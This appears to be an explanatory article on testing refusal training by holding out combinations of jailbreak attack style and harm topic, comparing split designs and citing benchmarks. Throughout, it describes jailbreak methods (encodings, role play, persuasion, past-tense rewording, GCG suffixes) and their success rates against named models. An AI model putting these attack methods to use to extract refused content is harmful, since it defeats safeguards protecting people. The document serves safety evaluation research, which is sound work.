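# Holding out combinations of attack style and harm topic when testing refusal training

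## Attack styles, harm topics and three ways to hold data out

Refusal training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests, such as a request for help with running a scam. Developers can train on only a small sample of the harmful requests that people will later send, so they need to check how well the model refuses requests outside that sample. They usually do this by holding data out, which means keeping some harmful requests out of training and testing the finished model on them. What they learn from the test depends on whether they hold out a whole kind of harm, a whole way of asking, or only certain pairings of the two.

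### Refusals and how researchers count them

A language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of documents. Alignment comes afterwards. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), which introduces a set of test requests for measuring refusals, describes two common alignment steps. Instruction tuning trains the model on instructions paired with good responses, and preference optimization shifts it towards the responses that raters prefer. Safety training is the part of alignment that deals with harm. Its examples pair harmful requests with refusals, and developers hope the model will then refuse new harmful requests too.

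Refusals can be hard to identify because a model can apologize and then help anyway. Xie and colleagues count a response as fulfilment if it contains substantial content that directly assists with the unsafe request, even if it also includes disclaimers. They count everything else as refusal, including a response that agrees to help but then provides no help.

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a response the model would otherwise refuse. The standard measure of how well jailbreaks work is the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test prompts that draw a response a judge labels harmful. The judge may be a person, a list of forbidden phrases or another language model, and the choice strongly affects the measured rate. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three models and scored the responses in three ways. One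 attack translated each request into a language that is rare in training data. Its average success rate was 96.0% when any response without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, and 2.7% when a language model checked whether the response gave a specific and convincing answer. In one batch of 50 responses to this attack, 31 only translated the request back into English.

The number of attempts also affects the measured success rate. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen and colleagues point out that this is about 60% for p = 1% and K = 90, even though each attempt still has only a 1% chance of success. Comparisons between two ways of holding data out therefore have to use the same judge and number of attempts, or the difference may come from the scoring.

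A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless, so researchers also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, using safe prompts that sound sensitive. *Blind Refusal* (2026) notes that safety training makes models decline harmful requests and also harmless ones with similar surface features. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses a 962-prompt selection from OR-Bench and 214 prompts from XSTest, and defines the over-refusal rate as the fraction of prompts that receive a direct or indirect refusal.

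The most informative harmless prompts for testing refusal training are benign counterparts, which share either the style or the topic vocabulary of a harmful request. For a ciphered request for a weapon, benign counterparts include a cooking question in a cipher and an ordinary question about the history of gun laws. If the model refuses the cooking question, it may be reacting to the cipher, and if it refuses the history question, it may be reacting to the word "gun".

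### The harm in a request and its wording

A harmful request has a harm topic, which is the kind of harm the person making it wants help with, and an attack style, which is how they word or present it. For example, someone who wants a letter that will trick people out of their savings can ask for it outright, ask the model to play a character who would write one, put the request into a code that the model has to decode, or argue at length that they have a good reason for wanting it. The topic is fraud in all four cases, but the style changes, and the same four styles could also be used for a request about weapons.

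The plain request also counts as a style, since it is a way of wording things. An attack family is a group of styles that work by a similar mechanism, such as ciphers and character encodings. A harm category is a named group of topics in a benchmark.

Several benchmarks treat style and topic as separate dimensions. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that searches automatically for jailbreaks and stores the best ones in a grid of ten risk categories by ten attack styles. Each cell in such a grid pairs one style with one topic. Xie and colleagues wrote ten requests for each of 44 topics, all as plain instructions. They then restated all 440 in 20 other ways, including slang, misspellings, persuasion, encodings and other languages, which produced 8,800 more prompts.

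They kept the two dimensions separate because the two had become correlated in earlier collections. Across the ten datasets they examined, requests about self-harm were less than a third as common as requests about fraud. Every prompt in AdvBench, a widely used collection, was an instruction, though other researchers had found that models can respond differently when the same request is phrased as a question. With data like these, a low refusal rate on a topic might come from the topic itself or from the wording most common in its prompts.

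MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, gives a more practical reason. In *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) report that users of the consortium's earlier benchmarks had trouble telling which kinds of manipulation a model resists and whether failures in one hazard category carry over to others under similar attacks. They therefore classify hazards by the harm that can occur and attacks by how an adversary tries to cause it, and call the two dimensions "complementary and orthogonal". Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) use the same division to build the test prompts in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*.

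Attack style and harm topic are orthogonal in the sense that an attacker can use any style with any topic. Their effects may or may not be additive. For example, role play might work well against a model's refusals on fraud but hardly at all against its refusals on weapons. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning the part of a combination's result that the separate effects of its style and topic do not predict.

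The categories can also overlap. Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge that theirs do, so nearly the same prompt can appear in several cells of the grid. When they switched off the filter that rejects close copies, the overlap in wording across the grid rose from 0.42 to 0.79 on a scale that ends at 1. This is a problem for anyone holding out particular cells, because a near-copy of a test prompt may be in a neighbouring cell used for training. Maple and colleagues address the overlap between attack categories by assigning each prompt to exactly one.

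### A grid of sixteen cells

A small grid is enough to show how the three ways of holding data out differ. Its rows are four attack styles (plain request, role play, encoding, persuasion) and its columns are four harm topics (fraud, weapons, self-harm, hacking). Each style and topic appears in at least one of the benchmarks by Samvelyan and Xie. For simplicity, the encoding row represents a whole attack family and the weapons column a whole harm category.

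| | Fraud | Weapons | Self-harm | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain request** | C | H | | |
| **Role play** | | C, H | | |
| **Encoding** | F | F, H | C, F | F |
| **Persuasion** | | H | | C |

The letters mark each split's test cells: C for the combination split, F for the attack-family split, and H for the harm-category split. A cell with two letters is a test cell in two splits. Each split trains on twelve cells and tests on four, so differences between the results come from which cells are missing from training, not how many.

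In the combination split, the test cells are the diagonal. The training data include harmful role-play requests about fraud, self-harm and hacking, and harmful weapons requests in plain, encoded and persuasive form, but no role-play requests about weapons. Likewise, for each of the other three test cells, training covers the style with three other topics and the topic in three other styles. This split tests whether refusals carry over to new pairings of familiar styles and topics, an ability known as compositional generalization. A researcher can test all sixteen cells in four runs by shifting the diagonal one column at a time and retraining for each shift.

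The attack-family split removes the encoding row from training. Refusal training covers all four topics in plain, role-play and persuasive form but includes no encoded requests. This tests whether the model still refuses when a harmful request is disguised in a way the training did not cover.

Real experiments are seldom as simple as leaving out one row. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) crosses 808 harmful requests with 12 attack styles, 9,696 prompts in all, and assigns half to training and half to testing. It trains its defence on only five of the styles, all of which place the original request inside other text. Six styles that rewrite the request appear only in the test and form a proper attack-family split. The seventh test-only style is another wrapper, chosen because its structure differs most from the rest. It is a milder test than the six rewriting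 styles because training included five other wrappers.

A researcher can also train on only one family. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) does this with a defence that selects and rescales some of a model's attention heads, the components that pass information between positions in a text. After training on plain harmful requests alone, the defended model rejected 96.44% of attacks on average, compared with 96.58% after training on three families. The over-refusal rates were also close, at 10.32% and 10.08%. Because the rejection rates are averages over the attacks, they may not show a weakness against one family.

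The harm-category split removes the weapons column from the training data. The remaining data pair all four attack styles with refusals on fraud, self-harm and hacking, but contain no harmful requests about weapons, however they are worded. This split tests whether refusals extend to a harm for which the safety training gave no examples. How new that harm is depends on how finely the benchmark divides its topics. Some of the datasets that Xie and colleagues reviewed have a single broad category for illegal activities, while others have separate ones for tax fraud or illegal drug use. Leaving out tax fraud while other frauds stay in training is a much smaller omission than leaving out everything illegal.

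### Two reference conditions

A result from any one of the three splits is hard to interpret on its own. If 12% of role-play requests about weapons succeed, that may be because the pairing was missing from training, or because it is difficult even for a model that trained on it. Adding two conditions, one easier than the splits and one harder, makes the result easier to interpret.

In the easier one, the new-prompts condition, all sixteen cells appear in training and the test uses other prompts from the same cells. This tests whether the model has learned anything beyond the exact prompts in its training data. Samvelyan and colleagues ran a test of this kind. They generated 15 complete grids of 100 prompts each, fine-tuned Llama 2-chat 7B, a small chat model from Meta, on refusals to the prompts in 12 of the grids, and tested it on the remaining 300 prompts. The attack success rate, as judged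 by GPT-4, fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when they reran their search against the retrained model, with the same styles and topics, the rate reached 39%. The 0.3% figure applies to prompts that the search had found against the old model, and familiar cells still contained prompts that worked against the new one.

The new-prompts condition also provides the baseline for the combination penalty. This penalty is the attack success rate on a cell when training left that cell out, minus the rate on the same cell when training included it, with equal amounts of training data. In a hypothetical case where role-play requests about weapons succeed 12% of the time when training left out that cell and 4% when training included it, the penalty is 8 percentage points, and the other 4 points are not due to the missing pairing.

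In the harder condition, called both-new, the model is tested on a style and a topic that were both left out of training. The researcher removes the encoding row and the weapons column, trains on the remaining nine cells, and tests on encoded requests about weapons. The other six removed cells are used for neither training nor testing. The model has had no refusal training on encoded requests or on weapons, so a refusal has to come from something more general than either. If the attack success rate is high, the researcher can't tell whether the style or the topic caused it.

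The conditions train on different numbers of cells, so the number of prompts per cell must vary to keep the totals equal. Suppose, again for illustration, that each of the three splits trains on 12 cells with 100 prompts per cell, or 1,200 in all. The new-prompts condition, with 16 cells, should then use 75 per cell, and the both-new condition, with nine cells, about 133. Otherwise a gap between conditions could come from the amount of training.

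"New" here means new to the safety training that the researcher controls. The model has almost certainly seen ciphers and texts about weapons in pretraining; otherwise it could hardly decode or answer the request. Earlier safety training is harder to account for, because a researcher can leave a cell out of the new data without knowing whether the old data covered it. Llama 2-chat, for example, had already been through its developer's safety training before Samvelyan and colleagues fine-tuned it.

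## The case for holding out combinations

Of the three splits, only the combination split tests new pairings of style and topic while keeping every style and every topic familiar from training. Suppose a model trained on this split answers a role-play request about weapons. The failure can't be due to an unfamiliar style or topic, because training included refusals of role-play requests and of requests about weapons, just no examples of the two together.

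Failures are harder to interpret when the split holds out a whole attack style or a whole topic. A model that saw no encoded requests in safety training may never have learned that coded text can hide a harmful request. Similarly, if the training included no weapons requests, the model may never have learned that its developer wants it to refuse them. These gaps can matter a great deal in practice, but finding one doesn't show whether the model could have applied the missing knowledge to new cases if it had learned it.

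Developers can also hardly avoid leaving some pairings out of training. SORRY-Bench has 44 topics and 21 styles, counting the plain request, which makes 924 pairings, and each new style adds 44 more. If refusals carry over to new pairings, a developer can teach a model to refuse requests in a new style with examples from only a handful of topics. Otherwise, the developer has to write examples for every pairing, and an attacker can look for the ones left out.

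### Atoms and compounds

The design comes from research on compositional generalization. Much of that research uses semantic parsing, the task of translating a sentence into a formal query or command that a computer can run. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) developed a precise way to build tests of compositional generalization. In their terms, an example's atoms are its primitive elements, and its compounds are the ways those elements combine. In their simplest illustration, a model trains on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and is tested on "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" Every name, verb and question pattern in the test also occurs in training, but in different combinations.

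Their splits follow two principles. First, every atom in the test set should also occur in the training set, and the distributions of atoms in the two sets should be as similar as possible. Second, the distributions of compounds should be as different as possible. The new compounds test composition, while matching the atoms keeps out other sources of difficulty, such as a verb that is common in the test set but rare in training.

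To check a split against these principles, they use the Chernoff coefficient, which measures how far two frequency distributions overlap:

C_α(P‖Q) = Σ_k p_k^α · q_k^(1−α)

Here p_k is the share of item k in the training set, q_k is its share in the test set, and the sum runs over all items. The coefficient is 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when they have no item in common. Divergence is 1 minus the coefficient. The atom divergence D_A is 1 − C_0.5, computed over atoms, and the compound divergence D_C is 1 − C_0.1, computed over compounds.

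The value of α sets how much the exact shares matter. At 0.5 the formula treats training and test alike, which suits atoms, because their shares should match. At 0.1 it gives a lot of weight to a compound that occurs in training at all, however rarely. A training share of 1% enters the sum as 0.01^0.1, or 0.63. Keysers and colleagues chose 0.1 because they care more about whether a compound occurs in training than about how often.

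To make a maximum compound divergence split, they look for the largest compound divergence they can get while keeping atom divergence at or below 0.02. Their program starts with empty training and test sets and adds one example at a time, picking the one that keeps both divergences closest to their targets. It can also remove examples, which reduces the risk of getting stuck on a poor split.

Most of their experiments use a dataset of 239,357 questions, largely about films and the people who make them, each paired with a database query. Rules generated every question, so the researchers knew its atoms and compounds exactly. They also split SCAN, an older dataset that pairs navigation commands with action sequences. The table gives the mean percentage accuracy of three kinds of neural network on a random split and on maximum compound divergence splits.

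| | Questions, random | Questions, maximum divergence | SCAN, random | SCAN, maximum divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **LSTM with attention** | 97.4 | 14.9 | 99.9 | 6.1 |
| **Transformer** | 98.5 | 17.9 | 100.0 | 1.1 |
| **Universal Transformer** | 98.0 | 18.9 | 99.9 | 1.2 |

A shortage of data probably doesn't explain the drop. All three networks stayed above 95% accuracy on the random split of the questions with a tenth of the training examples. Across splits, compound divergence also predicted accuracy far better than differences in length between training and test examples did (R² of 0.81 to 0.88, against 0.11 to 0.22).

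These were small networks trained on the task from scratch. Pretrained models do better but also lose accuracy on new combinations. In *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation*, Shaw, Chang and colleagues (2020) tested T5, a pretrained model from Google, on questions about American geography. Its 220-million-parameter version got 92.9% right on the standard split and 54.3% on a split with high compound divergence. *CompoST* (2025) tests more recent language models on turning questions into database queries. The best of its "classic" experiments scored 0.45 on the easy test set and 0.09 on the hard one, where the questions differ more from the training data. In another group of experiments, where the input contained all the necessary information, scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.57.

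### The sixteen cells in these terms

In the grid of attack styles and harm topics, the atoms are the four styles and the four topics, and each request contains only one compound, the pairing of its style and topic. If every cell contains the same number of prompts, each cell contributes one style and one topic to the count of atoms.

The combination split trains on twelve cells, which contain 24 atoms. Each style occurs three times among them and so does each topic, so every atom has a share of 3/24, or 1/8. The four test cells on the diagonal contain eight atoms, one of each, and again every share is 1/8. The atom divergence is therefore

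D_A = 1 − 8 × √(1/8 × 1/8) = 1 − 1 = 0.

Each of the twelve training pairings has a share of 1/12, and each of the four test pairings has a share of 1/4. No pairing is in both sets, so every term in the sum for compounds is zero, and D_C = 1 − 0 = 1.

Leaving out the encoding row changes the atoms too. In training, each of the three remaining styles has a share of 4/24 and encoding has none. In the test, encoding has a share of 4/8 and the other styles have none, so all the style terms are zero. Each topic still has a share of 1/8 in both sets, which gives

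D_A = 1 − 4 × √(1/8 × 1/8) = 1 − 1/2 = 0.5.

The same sum gives 0.5 for leaving out the weapons column. With the two reference conditions added, the full set looks like this:

| | Atom divergence | Compound divergence |
|---|---|---|
| **New prompts** | 0 | 0 |
| **Combination split** | 0 | 1 |
| **Attack-family split** | 0.5 | 1 |
| **Harm-category split** | 0.5 | 1 |
| **Both-new** | 1 | 1 |

All three splits test on new compounds, but only the combination split does so without new atoms. Moving from the new-prompts condition to the combination split changes only the compound figure in the table, and moving from the combination split to either of the others changes the atom figure. If a model does badly on an attack-family split, the researcher can't tell from that result how much of the failure comes from the unfamiliar style and how much would have appeared with any new pairing.

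The atom divergence is zero because every row and column loses the same number of cells to the test set. If a researcher moves one test cell so that the plain row loses two and the persuasion row loses none, every style and topic is still in training, but the divergence rises to about 0.11. That is more than five times the limit that Keysers and colleagues set. If a model refuses plain requests more reliably than other styles, the test would then overstate how well it handles new pairings.

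The limit is most useful for grids in which perfect balance is impossible. With 21 styles and 44 topics, only the whole grid includes the same number of cells from every row and the same number from every column, because 21 and 44 have no common factor. A researcher could hold out two cells from each row, 42 in all, each in a different column. Two topics would then have no test cell, but the atom divergence would be only about 0.012.

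Atom divergence doesn't directly measure how familiar the model is with the styles and topics in the test. If a researcher adds a fifth style, such as misspelling, to the training data for all four topics but keeps it out of the test, atom divergence rises from 0 to about 0.07, even though the model has just as many examples of every style and topic in the test as before. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) reports a similar problem with variants of SCAN. Adding made-up verbs to the training set raised both atom and compound divergence, but it also raised accuracy on a real verb that the model had to use in new combinations, whereas Keysers and colleagues had found that accuracy falls as compound divergence rises. The formula is therefore useful for checking what a split changes, but it doesn't reliably predict how hard the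 split will be, because difficulty also depends on how many other combinations the model has seen.

### Building the split

Holding out combinations first requires labeling the parts of each example. Keysers and colleagues could take the atoms of each question from the rules that generated it. Shaw and colleagues used questions written by people, so they took the atoms and compounds from the formal queries that served as answers. In a geography query, "longest" and "river" are atoms and "longest(river)" is a compound. This method doesn't work for refusal training, because the correct response to every harmful request is a refusal, which has no atoms or compounds to extract. Instead, the researcher has to label each request with a style and a topic.

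The safest way to get reliable labels is to write plain requests for each topic and then restate all of them in every style, as SORRY-Bench does. A role-play request about weapons will then use the same kind of role play as one about fraud. If separate teams wrote the requests for the two topics, the held-out combination might use a kind of role play that was absent from training, and the style would no longer be familiar.

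If requests are restated in different attack styles, the model may recognize a test request from its details, as when a weapons request appears in plain form in training and as role play in the test. The researcher should set aside some of the underlying requests, in all their versions, for testing and also remove near-copies in different cells.

The next step is to choose the test cells. Shaw and colleagues required only that every atom occur at least once in training. They swapped examples between the training and test sets until that was true, then kept swapping as long as compound divergence increased. Their results support the requirement but also suggest that it is too weak. An older type of split, which keeps whole query patterns out of training, doesn't require this, and on one database task 30.3% of its test examples contained an atom that was missing from training. T5 got 53.9%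 of those right and 61.6% of the rest. But on the geography questions, where every atom occurred in training, 53% of T5's errors involved an atom that appeared in only one training example. Taking test cells equally from every row and column avoids this problem, because each style and topic keeps most of its training data.

*Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (Yagcioglu, İnce and colleagues, 2024) uses a split that closely resembles the grid of styles and topics. Its data are videos of people working in kitchens, with 97 verb classes and 300 object classes. A model might see someone cut an onion and wash celery in training, then have to predict the cutting of celery in the test. The split has an atom divergence below 0.02 and a compound divergence above 0.6. A perfect split wasn't possible because real kitchens don't supply every pairing equally often. A researcher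 who writes the requests can fill every cell of the grid and so reach a compound divergence of 1.

The four pairings on any one diagonal may be unusually easy or hard, so the researcher should repeat the experiment with the diagonal in each of its four positions. Each run should use the same total number of prompts and training steps. Keysers and colleagues also advise against tuning settings such as the learning rate on examples that resemble the test set, since this leaks information about which combinations are missing. In a refusal experiment, the researcher can instead tune on new prompts from the cells used in training.

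### The combination penalty

The last step is to train a second model that does see the test cells. For a style s and a topic t, the combination penalty is

penalty(s, t) = ASR_without(s, t) − ASR_with(s, t),

where ASR is the attack success rate and both models get the same test prompts. One model trained on all sixteen cells can serve as the comparison for all four positions of the diagonal, so the whole experiment takes five training runs.

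Using the same test prompts for both models avoids a weakness in the comparison between random and maximum divergence splits, where the test questions differ as well as the training questions. In the first maximum divergence split by Keysers and colleagues, training questions were on average 13% shorter than test questions, so some of the lost accuracy may have come from harder test questions. The same problem may affect the comparison between the easy and hard test sets of *CompoST*. With the combination penalty, a cell that is hard for every model raises both attack success rates, and subtracting one from the other removes the shared increase.

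An experiment on language models that learn from worked examples in the prompt used a similar design. *Investigating the (De)Composition Capabilities of Large Language Models in Natural-to-Formal Language Conversion* (2025) compares a condition in which the examples cover every combination of elements in the test items with one in which each test item contains a combination missing from the examples. Mistral-large's scores were lower in the second condition, falling from 83.28 to 76.47 on one measure and from 98.45 to 95.98 on another. These differences are much smaller than those in the table of accuracies above, though the models and tasks also differ.

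Noise can easily hide a penalty of that size. In the earlier illustration, 12% of role-play requests about weapons succeed when that cell is held out of training, and 4% succeed when it is included. If each rate comes from 100 prompts, the 95% margin of error on the 8-point penalty is about plus or minus 7 points. Averaging over all sixteen cells at the same rates would reduce the margin to about 2 points. These margins reflect only the choice of prompts, and results also vary between training runs. Keysers and colleagues trained each network five times and made at least three splits for each level of divergence.

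The researcher also needs both models' over-refusal rates on benign counterparts from the test cells. Suppose the model trained without the cell refuses every role-play request, including a harmless one in which a museum guide explains the history of gun laws. Its attack success rate on role-play requests about weapons will be very low, and the penalty may be zero or negative. The researcher could not tell from that penalty whether the model had combined the style and the topic.

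### One answer for every harmful cell

The comparison with semantic parsing has an obvious weak point, which is that a model can refuse without assembling a new answer from parts. To answer who produced Inception, the model has to assemble a query that no training question had. In one of the splits by Keysers and colleagues, the most common mistake was leaving out a clause, for instance by ignoring "female" in a question about a female film producer. But the right response to a role-play request about weapons is a refusal, as it is for every other harmful request in the grid.

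In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to predict the result of applying several simple operations to a string of letters, such as sorting it or keeping only the vowels. Different sequences of operations sometimes compute the same function. Models trained only on final results did well on a new sequence if it was equivalent to one from training. When the researchers removed all such equivalences between training and test, their accuracy fell to nearly zero. The researchers conclude that a test combination should count as unseen only if it requires a new overall mapping from input to output.

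By that standard, the cells on the diagonal aren't new if we consider only harmful requests. The divergence formula doesn't capture this because, as Moisio and colleagues point out, it is calculated from inputs alone or outputs alone and ignores the relation between them. The diagonal split would have a compound divergence of 1 even if the correct response to every request were a refusal.

This objection limits what a good result can show. The fall from 98% to 18% in semantic parsing does not predict the size of the penalty for refusals, and a penalty near zero is weak evidence that the model composes anything. But the objection makes a large penalty more striking, because the model would have failed to refuse even though it had learned to refuse the same style with three other topics and the same topic in three other styles.

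For a developer who wants safe behaviour, the shared answer may not be a drawback. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes jailbreaking as a failure of invariance, in which rewording a request makes the model less likely to refuse even though the harmful intent is unchanged. The method trains a model to respond to a jailbreak as it would to the direct request. A developer with that aim wants to know whether the model still refuses when an attack style is combined with a new harm topic, regardless of how it produces the refusal internally.

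Supporting a claim about compositional generalization requires a harder task. Adding benign counterparts to the test cells helps, because no single response is then right for a whole cell. The model has to refuse the role-play request for a weapon and answer the one about the museum guide. But choosing between refusing and helping is still far simpler than writing a query, and a model may find a shortcut that gets both requests right. *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs* (2026) argues more broadly that tests of this kind look only at outputs and so can miss what a model understands about how an example is put together. It proposes having models generate the rules behind a task and judging those rules instead.

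### Labels that the model may not share

The other objection is that people drew up the lists of styles and topics, and a model may group requests differently. If it treats role play and persuasion as much the same thing, holding out role-play requests about weapons removes very little from training, because persuasive requests about weapons remain. The penalty will then be small, and the researcher may mistake this for an ability to combine familiar styles and topics.

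Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, collected 1,494 jailbreak prompts from 32 attack families to study how one model represents different attacks. They recorded the internal activations of Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small chat model, at the last token of each prompt. In a two-dimensional plot of these activations, prompts from different families overlapped substantially, even where their texts had little in common.

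The plot is suggestive, but it can't show that the model doesn't distinguish the families. Even 25 dimensions captured only 73% of the variation, so families that overlap in two dimensions may be far apart in others. Kang and colleagues also chose the last token because the decision to comply or refuse is largely concentrated there. Prompts could lie close together at that token because the model is about to respond to them in the same way, even if it represented their styles differently earlier.

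They also tested whether the model's own groupings are useful for training. They compared training prompts chosen to be as spread out as possible in the model's internal space with prompts chosen at random. With 100 attack prompts, the spread-out selection led to 498 explicit refusals on a benchmark of about 2,000 queries, against 461 for the random one. At every other training size they tried, it led to between 12 and 35 more refusals than random selection. The gain is modest, and they didn't test whether a selection balanced by human labels would have done as well.

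Human labels can also be too broad. A label such as "role play" may cover several styles that the model treats as distinct, so the held-out cell could contain a style that is new to the model. Using the same templates to restate the same requests in every column largely prevents this.

When the model treats two labels as the same, the researcher can vary which combinations training leaves out. In one run, training leaves out role-play requests about weapons but keeps the persuasive ones. In another, it leaves out both and adjusts the other rows and columns to keep the balance and the total amount of data unchanged. If the attack success rate on role-play requests about weapons is low in the first run and high in the second, the persuasive requests were probably substituting for the missing role-play requests in the first run.

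## The case for holding out a whole attack family

The combination split tests only attack styles that the developer knew about when preparing the training data. People who attack a deployed model can also use attacks that the developer never thought of. A test that resembles deployment should therefore keep an entire attack family out of training and then use it to attack the model.

This argument starts from the premise that developers can't put every rewording of a harmful request into the training data and so depend on the model to generalize from a few examples of each harmful behaviour (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024, *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*).

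The same paper shows how misleading a test on familiar attacks can be. One attack it compares, GCG, automatically searches for a string of tokens that makes a model comply when added to a request. Strings prepared on another model worked for 47% of harmful requests against GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% against the later GPT-4o. Rewriting the requests in the past tense worked for 47% against GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% against GPT-4o, according to the same judge. A developer who tested only the GCG strings would have seen a large improvement and missed the new weakness.

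### Mismatched generalization

One explanation for such weaknesses is mismatched generalization, a term from *Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?*, a 2023 paper by Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt. A model gets its abilities from a huge and varied body of text but learns to refuse from a much smaller, less diverse dataset. It can therefore answer some requests that its refusal training doesn't cover. For example, safety data are mostly in English, but the model may also read dozens of other languages.

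Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, studied safety training using a small artificial language. Each input contains two "task tokens", which stand for operations such as "design", followed by text tokens, which stand for the object of the operation. Each task token has a fixed rule for replacing one symbol with another. Whether an input is unsafe depends on the pairing of operation and object, just as designing a bomb is unsafe but designing a bicycle or explaining the history of bombs is not. They first trained a small transformer to carry out the operations, then gave it safety training in which the correct response to every unsafe input was a single "null" token.

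The language has twelve task tokens, and the safety training leaves out two. Each of those two specifies exactly the same operation as one of the other ten. This is like teaching a model to refuse a request in English and then making the request with a foreign verb it has also learned. If the model carries out the operation, it can't be because safety training never covered that operation or because the model hadn't learned what the token means.

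Inputs with the left-out tokens were among the stronger attacks in the experiment. To see why attacks worked, Jain and colleagues compared the network's internal activations for each input with the average for safe inputs and the average for unsafe ones. Safety training had moved these averages apart, but its weight changes had little effect on the successful attacks, whose activations were close to those of safe inputs. Because this analysis covers only successful attacks, it describes how failures happen but not how often a left-out token causes one.

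Strengthening refusal training may help, as well as adding examples. When the researchers moved the weights further in the direction safety training had taken them, the model trained with their weakest method became much more resistant to attacks and still handled safe inputs well. Some failures on unfamiliar wordings may therefore come from refusal training that is too weak, even if its examples are adequate.

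### The past tense as a test

The past-tense attack is so simple that few people would have thought to hold it out. It turns a request for instructions into a question about how people used to do the same thing. Andriushchenko and Flammarion took 100 harmful requests and had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite each one up to 20 times. An attack counted as successful if the judge rated the response to any of those attempts as harmful.

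With GPT-4 as the judge, the success rate rose from 1% for direct requests to 88% for past-tense ones against GPT-4o, from 0% to 53% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 0% to 27% against Llama-3 8B. With the two other judges, the past-tense rate against GPT-4o was 65% and 73%. Some of the increase for GPT-4o came from repeated attempts, but a single rewriting succeeded 57% of the time, which is the fairer comparison with 1%.

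None of these results comes from a controlled split, because the researchers didn't know what was in the models' safety data. The researchers suggest that the data may have contained more harmful requests about the future or about hypothetical events, since future-tense rewritings worked less well (61% against GPT-4o and 5% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet). The result closest to an attack-family split is for R2D2, a model trained specifically to resist GCG. The attack success rate against it rose from 23% for direct requests to 98% for past-tense ones, so training against one attack family had given it little protection against another.

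The researchers also tested the effect of including past-tense requests in the training. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on the other 50. They mixed in different amounts of ordinary conversation to limit over-refusal, which they measured on 100 borderline harmless requests.

| Share of refusals in the training mix | Past-tense attack success | Over-refusal |
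|---|---|---|
| **No fine-tuning** | 74% | 3% |
| **2%** | 24% | 6% |
| **5%** | 0% | 22% |
| **10%** | 2% | 32% |
| **30%** | 0% | 61% |

The model could clearly learn to refuse these requests, though often with serious side effects. It's less clear how much of the improvement came from the past-tense wording, because no comparison run used the same number of refusals to direct requests. The harmless requests matched the harmful ones in topic, so they don't directly test whether the model had begun to refuse ordinary questions about history.

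OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before answering, were the newest in the study. The attack succeeded on 84% of requests to o1-mini and 78% of requests to o1-preview, but many of the answers were generic and so less useful to an attacker. All these models are at least two years old, so the figures are a poor guide to how current models behave.

More recently, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) tested other attacks in *How I Aligned Your Model*, wrapping harmful requests in ten jailbreak templates from PyRIT, an existing toolkit for attacking models. The average success rate was below 0.1% for Qwen3.5-27B and 0.2% for GPT-OSS-20B, but 10.3% for Llama-3.3-70B and 31.8% for the 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus, a Swiss open model. The two most resistant models also refused many harmless requests in the same wrappers. Qwen refused 31.1% of them, compared with 3.5% without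 a wrapper, and GPT-OSS refused 56.0%, compared with 31.8%. At least some of their resistance therefore seems to be a reaction to the wrapper. And because developers can train on published templates, a low success rate doesn't show how a model would handle an attack family absent from its training.

### Training on one family at a time

*AttentionSwitch* provides a more controlled test because its researchers chose the defence's training prompts. They tested the defence on five open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, using 235 prompts from each of nine attacks. Without the defence, the models rejected about 71% of attacks, with over-refusal of about 9%. With a defence trained only on plain harmful requests, they rejected more than 96%, with over-refusal of about 10%. That defence stopped most of the attacks that worked without it, and did about as well on average as one trained on three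 attack families.

This is surprising because the training set contained only 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts. But the models could already refuse, and the defence trained them to produce refusals based on their earlier ones. The experiment shows that a small intervention can extend existing refusals to other kinds of attack. It doesn't show that a model could learn to refuse from plain requests alone, because earlier safety training may have included any of the nine attacks.

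The researchers also introduced a leak of the kind Keysers and colleagues warn about by tuning the defence's settings on a validation set that included human-written jailbreaks and GCG strings. When they later trained on plain requests alone, those two families were absent from the training prompts but had already influenced the settings. The other six attacks were in neither the validation set nor the training prompts.

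The averages hide weaknesses against particular families. After training on plain requests, the defended DeepSeek model rejected 93.19% of human-written jailbreaks. After training on three families, including five examples of human-written jailbreaks, it rejected 72.77%. OpenChat rejected 85.11% and 74.04% respectively. With 60 harmful training prompts instead of 15, the three-family defence rejected 98.72% on DeepSeek and 94.47% on OpenChat, so the problem may be specific to very small training sets. Still, researchers can't assume that including a family in training will make a model better at resisting it.

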